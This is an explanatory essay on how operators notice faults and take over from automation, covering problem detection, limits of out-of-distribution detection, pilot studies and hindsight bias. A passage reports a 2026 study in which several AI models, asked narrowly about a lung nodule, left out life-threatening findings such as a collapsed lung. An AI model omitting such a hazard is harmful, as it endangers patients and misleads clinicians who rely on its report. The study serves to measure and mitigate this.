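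Experiments conflict on whether people are better at noticing failures when they control a system by hand. In a study by Ephrath and Curry, fifteen professional pilots landed a simulator in zero visibility and missed failures only on the axis they were flying by hand. Kessel and Wickens had people follow a moving target with a joystick, and repeatedly found that those in active control detected failures faster than those who watched. William Rouse suggested in 1981 that manual control helps when it gives people cues about the failure and leaves them enough spare attention to use them, an explanation Gawron finds plausible. It would fit both results, since landing in zero visibility takes most of a pilot's attention and following a target leaves some to spare.

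### Noticing as reinterpretation

Participants in these experiments generally knew to look for failures and had some idea of what one would look like. Operators in an unanticipated situation may have neither advantage. In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) studied how people first become concerned during real work. They reviewed more than 1,000 incidents from earlier interviews with nurses, fire commanders, weather forecasters, naval officers and others, and also interviewed five wildland firefighters and three surgeons.

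Cowan proposed in 1986 that people recognise a problem when small discrepancies between the actual and the desired state accumulate past a threshold. Klein and colleagues thought this left out the hardest part, seeing that something is a discrepancy at all.

Their main example comes from a neonatal intensive care unit, where an experienced nurse was supervising a trainee who had nearly finished her orientation. Walking past an incubator, the experienced nurse noticed that the baby's colour was off and its skin was mottled. She looked closer and found a slightly rounded belly, an unstable temperature and a heel that was still bleeding several minutes after a blood test. She told the doctor at once that they were in serious trouble with this baby, who was developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

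The trainee had much of the same information. She had seen the temperature fall over four successive readings, but she interpreted each one as a baby getting cold and turned up the heat in the incubator. She was acting like an automated controller compensating for a leak, because her adjustments treated the symptom while the cause continued to develop.

Klein and colleagues use the word "frame" for the story or explanation through which a person understands events. The frame determines what counts as evidence. A nurse who has sepsis in mind will see mottled skin as a warning, while one who doesn't may notice it and attach no importance to it. They suggest that in subtle cases, recognising the clue and reinterpreting the situation may be the same mental act.

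People sometimes notice a problem because something they expect does not happen. During the 1991 Gulf War, a US naval commander received a report that Iraq had fired an Exocet missile in his general direction. He prepared his crew to defend the ship, but noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about a missile, though all of them should have detected one. He concluded, correctly, that the report was probably wrong. A sensor could have flagged the missing messages only if someone had first worked out what the other ships should be doing.

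The study's evidence is only suggestive, and Klein and colleagues treat the interviews as a source of hypotheses. They accept that discrepancies can simply add up, but they deliberately concentrated on subtle incidents, so their cases cannot show how often this happens. They also did not count how often each pattern occurred. Their interviewees already knew how the events had turned out, which may have made the early signs seem clearer in memory than they were at the time. In half of the neonatal incidents, the nurses were already alert for trouble, but it is hard to tell how much this helped without knowing how often alert nurses found nothing.

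A longer list of alarms may help only with problems that somebody has already imagined. Operators also need alternative explanations to test the readings against, and they acquire most of these through experience.

### Holding on to a wrong diagnosis

Experience can also make it harder to notice that something is wrong. Klein and colleagues describe research by De Keyser and Woods on operators in nuclear plants, steel mills and similar settings during real and simulated emergencies. The operators who got into difficulty had usually started with an interpretation that was correct at the time, or at least plausible on the evidence they had. When the situation changed or new evidence came in, they kept that interpretation and explained the evidence away. De Keyser and Woods call this fixation. Klein and colleagues suspect that experts may be especially prone to it, because they know more ways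 to explain away a reading that doesn't fit.

Operators are more likely to fixate when several faults occur at once, because they may attribute every symptom to the first fault they find. They can also become absorbed in that fault. In an experiment that Gawron reviews, 39 maritime students faced disturbances in a ship's systems, some real and some false alarms, and worked through them one at a time. She compares this tunnel vision with the crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami in December 1972. The crew were preoccupied with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was slowly descending.

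Operators are sometimes right to doubt their instruments, as another of Klein and colleagues' nurses was. She was looking after a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaking, which suggested low blood sugar. A quick test gave a reading between 45 and 90, above the critical level of 45. She repeated it several times and each time believed the result was wrong. Finally she asked a visiting laboratory worker for a proper blood test, which gave 25.

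Up to that last step, she behaved much like a fixated control room operator, forming an early opinion and rejecting one contrary reading after another. Fixated operators presumably feel as sure as she did, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone is right. An independent test protected her because it could have proved her wrong.

A new person can provide a similar check. Klein and colleagues, citing 1987 work by Woods and others, report that people who joined an emergency late often diagnosed the problem correctly when the original crew had not. The newcomers had not committed to the wrong explanation. But they also arrived after more evidence had come in and saw it all together instead of piece by piece, so some of their success may have come from better information. An experiment could separate these two explanations by giving one group the evidence in its original order and another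 group all of it at once. If both groups did equally well, the newcomers' advantage would come mainly from the later evidence.

Klein and colleagues also speculate that explaining away a series of small anomalies makes people more resistant to a conclusive one, until they suddenly abandon the old explanation. If so, slow faults carry an added danger, because they give operators many small signs to explain away before a conclusive one appears.

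### Can the machine recognise something new?

An ordinary alarm depends on its designer having chosen the right variable and limit. Novelty detection, which machine learning researchers usually call out-of-distribution detection, covers methods meant to recognise any input unlike those a machine was built or trained for. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose AI models, explains that these methods flag unfamiliar inputs for further scrutiny because models can be confident and wrong about rare cases.

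A typical detector gives each input a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Many detectors take the score from a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach is fundamentally flawed, because a classifier learns only what separates its own categories from one another.

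A model trained to tell cats from dogs calculates one number for "cat" and one for "dog" for each photograph, then turns them into probabilities. If the numbers are 2 and 6, the probability of "dog" is e⁶ / (e² + e⁶), or about 98 per cent. A photograph of an aeroplane that happens to share a feature the model uses to recognise dogs could also produce 2 and 6, and the model would classify it as a dog with 98 per cent confidence. The two probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so the model cannot assign any probability to "neither". A detector that flags only low-confidence results would miss the aeroplane.

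Other detectors measure how far the model's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training images. Li and colleagues trained a small model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether such a detector would identify dogs as new. Training had not required the model to distinguish cats from dogs, so it represented them similarly. Given one familiar image and one image of a dog, the detector would rate the dog as less familiar only about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

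They also tested 14 larger image models with detectors based on confidence, and set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. On average, over 60 per cent of unfamiliar images passed as well. Suppose one in 1,000 of an operator's inputs is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 inputs, the detector would flag fewer than 40 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, along with 5 per cent of the 99,900 familiar ones, which is 4,995 false alarms. The operator would have to examine more than 120 alerts to find each unfamiliar input, and would soon have good reason to ignore the alerts.

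Adding a category for "anything else" works when designers can supply examples that resemble the surprises to come, but they can't do that for situations they didn't anticipate. Li and colleagues trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly placed bottles and cans in the extra category but failed with hamsters, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Larger models helped somewhat, but even with the largest one they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, any detector using the model's internal representations would have an error of over 5 per cent on a difficult set of images.

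Flagging everything new would not be ideal. A hospital, for example, may want a model to read scans from a new machine correctly instead of rejecting them. When Li and colleagues trained a model to be uncertain about a broad set of unusual images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images dropped by more than 10 per cent.

### When novelty detection cannot be learned

These results leave open whether a cleverer method could succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied the question mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They asked whether an algorithm trained only on familiar examples can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error rate, given enough examples. The algorithm must do this for every pairing of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration,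 because nobody knows in advance which one will occur.

Researchers have proved that no algorithm can learn to reliably detect abnormal inputs from examples of normal operation alone if normal and abnormal inputs may overlap without restriction. For example, a temperature of 50 degrees might occur both in normal operation and during a fault. Whether a detector should flag it depends on how often faults produce that temperature, and examples of normal operation contain no information about this.

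Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible to learn even when they never overlap with familiar ones. Fang and colleagues proved this under extra conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the result and disproved one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures. It showed that an algorithm can fail even with no limit fixed in advance on the number of examples it can use. For example, if the algorithm has been given normal temperatures of 20 and 22 degrees, those readings don't rule out that 21 degrees occurs only during a fault. Any finite list of readings has gaps like this.

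They also found conditions under which detection can succeed. Suppose an engineer knows that temperatures during a fault always differ by more than 5 degrees from every normal temperature. The algorithm can then accept any reading within 5 degrees of a normal example and flag the rest. It never misses a fault, because no fault is that close to a normal reading. At first it also flags normal temperatures that are not close to any example, but these false alarms become rarer as it receives more examples. An engineer who also knows the maximum width of the normal range can calculate beforehand how many examples will be enough.

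The guarantee depends on knowing the size of the gap, which nobody knows for a fault that nobody has thought of. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the 2022 paper, concludes that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere, and that designers need different detectors for different settings. It also shows that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style.

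Garov and Chaudhuri write that novelty detection works reasonably well in practice, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' verdict. The choice of test may partly explain the difference. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and the standard benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a clear gap. Li and colleagues found some of the worst results where the new inputs resembled the old. Amazon's outage was closer to the second case, because the plan that went live had once been good and only its age was abnormal. A detector might have found nothing odd in the plan's addresses. Checking the plan's age could have caught it, but only if someone had thought to include age.

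Research in 2026 has moved towards large AI models. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) observes that language models learn from such a wide range of web text that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar has become blurry. Most existing detectors also need a classifier, which a text-generating model usually lacks. *AP-OOD* (2026) presents a detector for text-generating models that uses information about each word or word fragment, and reports better detection in summarisation and translation. Its example of an unfamiliar input is a cooking recipe given to a model trained to summarise news, which is fairly easy to detect because a recipe looks quite unlike a news story.

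*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) notes that methods built for a single change get worse when several changes coincide. It gives the example of a medical question that involves an unfamiliar group of patients, a recent guideline and a new format. This is the machine learning version of the problem Perrow described, in which fairly ordinary parts combine in an unusual way.

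### Hazards a model can describe but leaves out

An AI model may also fail to mention a hazard that it can recognise. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) compares this with inattentional blindness, people's failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else. In an earlier experiment that Shin cites, researchers added a matchbox-sized image of a gorilla to a chest scan, and 83 per cent of the radiologists searching the scan for lung nodules failed to report the gorilla.

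In June 2026 Shin gave four models 64 written descriptions of scans, each containing a lung nodule and a separate, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in only 8 per cent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 per cent. When told to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, all four left out the dangerous finding every time.

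The last result is weak evidence of anything like blindness, because the models did as they were told. Shin replies that people who miss the gorilla are also following an instruction, which narrows their attention. But the experiment measured only what the models reported, so it can't distinguish failing to see something from seeing it and obeying an instruction not to mention it. The result for the ordinary work-up is more worrying, because a doctor who asks for details about a nodule would certainly want to hear about a collapsed lung, and the request did not forbid mentioning it.

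Shin then tested three more capable models on 24 of the scenarios. GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction. However, only 9 cases with the work-up request and 21 with the strict one gave usable comparisons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the finding in at most 9 per cent of cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 per cent, and in one reply said it could not "ethically ignore" it. Claude still mentioned it in 96 per cent of cases when the instructions explicitly forbade any other finding or safety warning and said that including one would count as a failure. Shin therefore thinks the difference depends more on how companies train their models than on size or reasoning ability.

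The most practical result came from having a second model check the first. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the nodule reports that GPT-4o mini had written, along with the original descriptions, and asked it to flag any critical finding the reports had left out. GPT-4o mini had omitted the dangerous finding in all 24 cases, and Claude flagged every one. On 24 similar descriptions with no such finding, Claude raised three false alarms. None was about a nonexistent emergency. One was a challenge to the advice about the nodule, and the other two were about missing details.

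Much like the newcomer in a control room, the second model had all the evidence and no commitment to the first task. But the scenarios were short texts built from templates, and other AI models judged the answers, so the rates could be quite different in a hospital. The hazards were also ones that any medical textbook covers. A second model can restore what the first left out only if it recognises the hazard itself, and Shin's experiment included no hazard that was new to both models.

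## How well do people cope when they have to take over?

Operators who notice a fault may have to run the process themselves, perhaps after months in which the automation did nearly all the work. Bainbridge argued that they are least ready to take over when the task is hardest. Later studies of airline pilots support much of her argument, although manual skill seems to last better than she feared.

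### Why watching is poor preparation

Bainbridge started with manual skill, citing studies in which operators moved a plant to a new level of output. Experienced operators made very few adjustments and the output changed smoothly, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. Such skills fade without use, particularly the sense of when to make a correction and how large it should be. An experienced operator who has spent a long time watching the automation may therefore control the plant like a beginner.

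Suppose a reactor is 10 degrees too cold and responds fully to each adjustment within a minute. An operator with a good feel for the controls corrects the error in one adjustment. An operator who always makes 1.8 times the necessary adjustment will find the reactor 8 degrees too hot a minute later, then 6.4 too cold, then 5.1 too hot. If the operator makes 2.2 times the necessary adjustment, the errors grow from 10 degrees to 12, 14.4 and 17.3. The operator can't easily tell from these swings whether the plant is faulty or the corrections are too strong, and each new correction adds to the workload.

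Operators also need to understand the process, because they have to invent a strategy when no procedure fits. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge compared unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, since people remember little of what they never apply. Many of the operators watching automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and she reported a worry that later generations would lack those skills.

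Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs a current picture of the process. This picture consists more of predictions and decisions that will be useful later than of raw readings, and it takes time to build. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must take over from automation immediately has to act on very little information.

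A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so the operator probably has to do something unusual. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have neither. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### Which skills fade?

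Much of the evidence comes from aviation. For the 2013 report *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, PARC/CAST, a working group of the FAA and the airline industry, reviewed 26 accidents that involved automated flight systems. Over 60 per cent of the accident reports identified an error in manual handling, and over half described pilots who were out of the control loop.

These figures are consistent with Bainbridge's argument but do not prove it, because pilots also made handling errors before cockpits were automated. Almost every group of airline staff and manufacturers that PARC/CAST interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skill. Few had direct evidence, since airlines do not usually collect any. Many trainers thought their regular tests would not reveal a decline, because pilots know in advance which exercises they must fly by hand.

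PARC/CAST also had data from trained observers who rode in the cockpit on 9,155 ordinary flights, which avoids the bias of looking only at accidents. The observers recorded go-arounds, in which a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. Pilots rarely fly this manoeuvre, which requires quick changes to power, flaps and flight path. When crews went around after an unstable approach, 98 per cent of them exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Lack of practice is a plausible reason, but go-arounds may also be difficult in themselves, and the figures do not compare crews who practise them often with crews who don't.

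In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested more directly whether skills fade, by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots, even those who said they seldom practised, could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

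The study therefore supports Bainbridge's claims about knowledge and the operator's picture of the current situation more than her claim about manual skill. Flying by hand may be more like riding a bicycle, which people can still do after years without practice, than like remembering facts learned at school. But the pilots in the study were professionals who had learned to fly by hand long before, so it gives little evidence about people who have supervised automation for their whole careers, the group Bainbridge worried about most.

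### The same emergency in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, had earlier worked with two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, to find out whether emergency training prepares pilots for real emergencies. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the society that published the study, reports that they put 18 active 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies in the form the pilots knew from training. All 18 responded correctly every time.

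The researchers then presented the same emergencies in circumstances unlike the usual drills, and this time the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*. The emergencies were a stall (in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle), wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure on take-off.

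The same pilots faced the same emergencies in both forms and had just shown that they knew what to do, so a lack of skill in responding cannot explain the difference. They had trouble working out which emergency they were in, and Geven commented that recognition is a skill people have to learn. In a standard drill, the trainee knows what is coming and when, so does not have to recognise it.

The three emergencies in the study were also a fairly easy kind of surprise, because each has a known correct response that the pilots had practised. Pilots would presumably do worse in an unanticipated situation, where no such response exists, but the experiment did not measure how much worse.

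Part of the difficulty is physical. Diarra and colleagues distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is an automatic reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. It disrupts simple movements for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and it can impair a person's ability to process information for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise occurs when what someone perceives doesn't match what they expect, so a subtle fault in the automation can surprise a pilot without startling them. Surprise lasts longer when the person has to revise their understanding of the situation.

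*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which pilots who were more severely startled took longer to respond to sounds in a second task. But when the researchers compared whole scenarios, responses were not slower in the more startling ones. They attributed this to other differences between the scenarios, such as workload.

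### Can training prepare people for surprises?

Bainbridge recognised that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She recommended teaching operators general strategies and giving them practice with improbable events known only to the trainer.

Annemarie Landman and colleagues in the Netherlands tested a version of this idea with 20 airline pilots, split into two groups of ten. The pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which handled quite differently from an airliner. Each made 14 practice runs with a failed engine or rudder. One group knew what would fail and flew the same few runs repeatedly. For the other group, the researchers varied the order and timing of the failures, the side of the aircraft affected and the wind. Before each new problem, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong.

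All the pilots then flew from a different airport. The right engine gradually lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Both faults resembled ones they had practised, but the landing was new. If a pilot slowed down as usual while the good engine was still producing a lot of thrust, the aircraft would turn and roll more strongly than the controls could counteract. A pilot who understood this could land at a higher speed than normal, or descend more steeply with little power.

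The pilots who had trained with variety took longer to identify the failures during practice, but in the surprise test they understood the situation better and performed better. Landman told Inside Science that training can never be as surprising as a real emergency, but that unpredictable scenarios let pilots practise gathering information, forming an explanation and testing it.

On a separate flight in the same experiment, the airspeed indicator began to read further and further below the true speed, a fault unrelated to engines or rudders. The two groups did not differ significantly on this flight, so varied practice may have taught the pilots more about uneven thrust without making them better at handling surprises in general. With only ten pilots in each group, though, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

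This matters for unanticipated situations because a trainer can vary only the faults that somebody has thought of. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) expect checklists to become less adequate as aircraft acquire more possible states than anyone can list. They also expect surprises to become rarer and less alike as automation improves, in which case experience with one surprise would help less and less with the next.

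### One failed takeover and two that worked

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigators' findings, the aircraft lost all three airspeed readings, the flight controls changed to a degraded mode and the autopilot disconnected, which probably startled the crew. The pilot at the controls had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude. He began to climb, stalled the aircraft without realising it, and kept making the wrong inputs until it hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

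On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese shortly after taking off from New York and lost thrust in both engines. The crew landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The two crews had roughly the same amount of time, so time alone cannot explain the difference in outcome.

The two crews had very different information. The New York crew saw the birds and felt the engines lose power. Their instruments worked and they could see the river in daylight, so they did not have to work out what was wrong and could concentrate on where to land. The Air France crew had unreliable readings and could not see the horizon. Their stall warning sounded for almost a minute, then stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the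 right thing to do, the measured speed rose and the warning started again.

Neither crew had rehearsed its exact emergency. The New York crew's checklist for losing both engines assumed a much higher altitude, and they had no time to finish it. But every pilot learns in basic training to glide to a landing place, and PARC/CAST notes that the automation that stops the A320 from flying at too steep an angle also helped. On the Air France flight, the degraded mode had removed the equivalent protection just as the pilot needed it.

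The crews also differed in how well they understood their situation at the start. A crew that has just taken off is busy flying the aircraft and knows where it is and what it is doing. Key.Aero's *Aviation safety* quotes an account of the New York emergency in which the two pilots had no time to discuss the situation, but each understood it and had already begun to do his part. The Air France pilots had to work out what was happening from scratch, late at night, while the aircraft was already climbing towards a stall. Bainbridge's argument closely fits their situation.

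Time can still make a great difference. On 4 November 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst soon after take-off from Singapore, and the fragments damaged many of the aircraft's systems. The cockpit displays produced dozens of fault messages, and the checklists for them had not been written for so many simultaneous failures. But the aircraft could still fly, so the five pilots who happened to be in the cockpit had time to work through the messages, which took most of an hour, and then to test how the aircraft handled. They landed safely almost two hours after the engine burst.

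Three flights cannot show how much each of these differences mattered, particularly since they are famous because of how they ended. The Air France flight also ended unusually badly for the fault that started it. In the preceding months, other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice, kept control and landed, but few people outside the industry heard of those flights.

### Rescues that nobody records

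In a study for NASA, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) found that reporting systems collect errors and failures but have no systematic way to record what pilots and air traffic controllers do well. The people they interviewed also saw no reason to report coping with disturbances, because they regarded it as an ordinary part of the job.

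A few rescues do get recorded because they came close to disaster. In August 2005 the software on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth began using data from a sensor it had earlier identified as faulty, and the aircraft pitched up violently. The crew had no specific guidance in their manuals, but they regained control and returned to Perth. In January 2008 both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power on the final approach to Heathrow. PARC/CAST quotes the investigators as calling this loss of power unprecedented. The pilots kept the wings level until the aircraft hit the ground just short of the runway, and everyone survived.

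PARC/CAST reviewed 20 such "major incidents" alongside its 26 accidents. Malfunctions were a factor in about four of the accidents (15 per cent) and at least eleven of the major incidents (more than half). Crews in this sample who faced malfunctions therefore avoided an accident more often than not. The sample understates their success, because investigators open a formal inquiry into a rescue only when it was dramatic.

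NASA researchers have tried to estimate how many successes the record omits. Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, combine three figures, and Barshi (2025), in *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, gives the full calculation:

1. Airlines made about 244 million jet departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016, and 388 of them ended in accidents.
2. Human error contributes to up to 80 per cent of accidents, which would be 310 of the 388.
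3. Pilots intervene to manage malfunctions on 20 per cent of normal flights, which would be about 48.8 million flights.

| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots managed a malfunction | 48,799,922 | not estimated |
| Human error contributed | not estimated | 310 |
| All flights | 243,999,612 | 388 |

According to *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the North American pilots' union ALPA, pilots intervened to keep flights safe about 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed (48.8 million divided by 310).

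The 20 per cent figure comes from the observers on those 9,155 flights. If the flights were a random sample, chance would shift the percentage by less than one point either way, but the airlines that took part may not resemble airlines in general. PARC/CAST wrote that malfunctions were "a threat" on 20 per cent of normal flights, and Holbrook and colleagues reworded this as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention". The change is defensible, since PARC/CAST also says that crews must deal with malfunctions, but dealing with one may involve only reading a checklist and switching to a backup.

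A more serious problem is that nobody knows how many of the 48.8 million flights would have crashed if the pilots had done nothing. If one in 10,000 would have, pilots prevented 4,880 accidents, almost 16 for each one in which human error played a part. If one in a million would have, they prevented only 49, far fewer than the 310 involving human error. The break-even point is one in 157,000. The true rate seems likely to be higher than that, so the researchers are probably right that pilots prevent more accidents than they cause. Pilots also prevent accidents that bad weather or a controller's mistake might otherwise cause. But the evidence does not support the claim that they prevent anywhere near 157,000 accidents for each one they cause.

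The two empty cells in the table show another weakness. The calculation counts a success whenever a pilot manages a malfunction, but it counts an error only when an accident follows. The observers' record of go-arounds illustrates that pilots make many errors on flights that end safely, and a fair comparison would include these errors. The 80 per cent is also an upper figure for civil and military aviation together, and it includes errors by people other than pilots.

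Barshi goes further and credits human capabilities with all 243,999,612 flights that ended safely, or 628,865 for each accident. People contribute to every flight, but so do engines, radar and autopilots, and by the same reasoning each of them could be credited with all the safe flights.

The estimate is less informative about situations that designers did not foresee than its size suggests. PARC/CAST writes that most ways equipment can fail are well understood and covered by backups or procedures. Designers had therefore probably anticipated most of the 48.8 million malfunctions, and crews probably had checklists for them. A machine could in principle follow many of the same checklists. The cases that matter here are the far fewer in which no checklist existed or the checklist did not fit. Some of the people PARC/CAST interviewed thought these cases were becoming more common, because aircraft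 systems are now so closely integrated that manufacturers cannot test every combination of failures.

Better data may come from programmes that have begun to record good performance. American Airlines and Southwest Airlines both have teams that collect such data from their pilots, according to an article by the president of Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university in Florida. Researchers there are developing a language model to search American accident reports for what crews did well. A count of all malfunctions without a usable checklist, including those that ended uneventfully, would be more useful than either for judging how well people take over, because failures could then be measured as a share of all such cases.

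## Why does the better decision look obvious afterwards?

Most people who judge a takeover already know how it ended. Anyone who reads about the Air France flight can see that the pilot should have lowered the nose, because the reader knows the aircraft had stalled, which the pilot did not know.

Psychologists distinguish two errors in judging past decisions. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a man bets his savings that a coin will land heads, and wins. One friend accepts that the odds were even but calls the bet a good decision because it paid off, which is outcome bias. Another thinks the bet was foolish but claims the coin was always likely to land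 heads, which is hindsight bias.

### Predicting a war that is over

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first direct experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence presenting one of four possible outcomes as what had really happened, though in the Gurkha account only the British victory was true. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been.

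| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Students who were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won thought a Gurkha victory had been almost twice as likely as did students who were told no outcome. Fischhoff ran 24 such comparisons across four events. In all of them, the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who had been told it, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

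Knowing the outcome also changed what students counted as evidence, so it acted as a frame in Klein and colleagues' sense. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

People can learn from what happened, so raising an estimate after learning the outcome is not always a mistake. Fischhoff therefore told another 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't been told. Another 94 students guessed how students who didn't know the outcome had answered. Those who knew the outcome themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. In a related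 study, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had for the events they believed had occurred. An operator who tells an inquiry "I should have known" may therefore be misremembering how likely the outcome seemed beforehand.

Fischhoff thought people absorb an outcome into their understanding of an event so quickly that they don't notice their understanding has changed. He also suggested that they reason backwards from the result. Someone who solves a maze from the exit may never see where a person starting at the entrance would get lost.

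Later researchers have mostly confirmed the effect, but it is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are close. If estimates follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 per cent of people who don't. Effects were larger for almanac questions than for real events and case histories, which are closer to what an accident inquiry examines. Studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects.

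Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one success with 890 participants in 2021 and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. The pooled evidence suggests that the bias almost certainly exists, though it may not appear in every group. But a shift of about ten points would only raise a 30 per cent chance to 40 per cent, so something else must make the better decision look as obvious as it often does.

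### Good decisions that turn out badly

To isolate outcome bias, an experiment has to prevent the result from changing people's view of how likely it was. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) did this by stating the odds. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. Twenty students rated this and similar decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They saw each decision twice, some way apart, with different endings. The decision to operate received an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

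The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description said, so in another experiment Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or gamble on an 80 per cent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Forty students rated his choice from −30 to 30. When he gambled, they gave his choice an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they gave it an average of 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

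Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most of them thought outcomes should count, whereas when Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, seven said outcomes should not count and one was unsure. The 2023 ratings may therefore partly reflect a different idea of what makes a decision good. But the 44 participants who thought outcomes should not count also rated the decision higher after a success, at 1.71 against 0.96.

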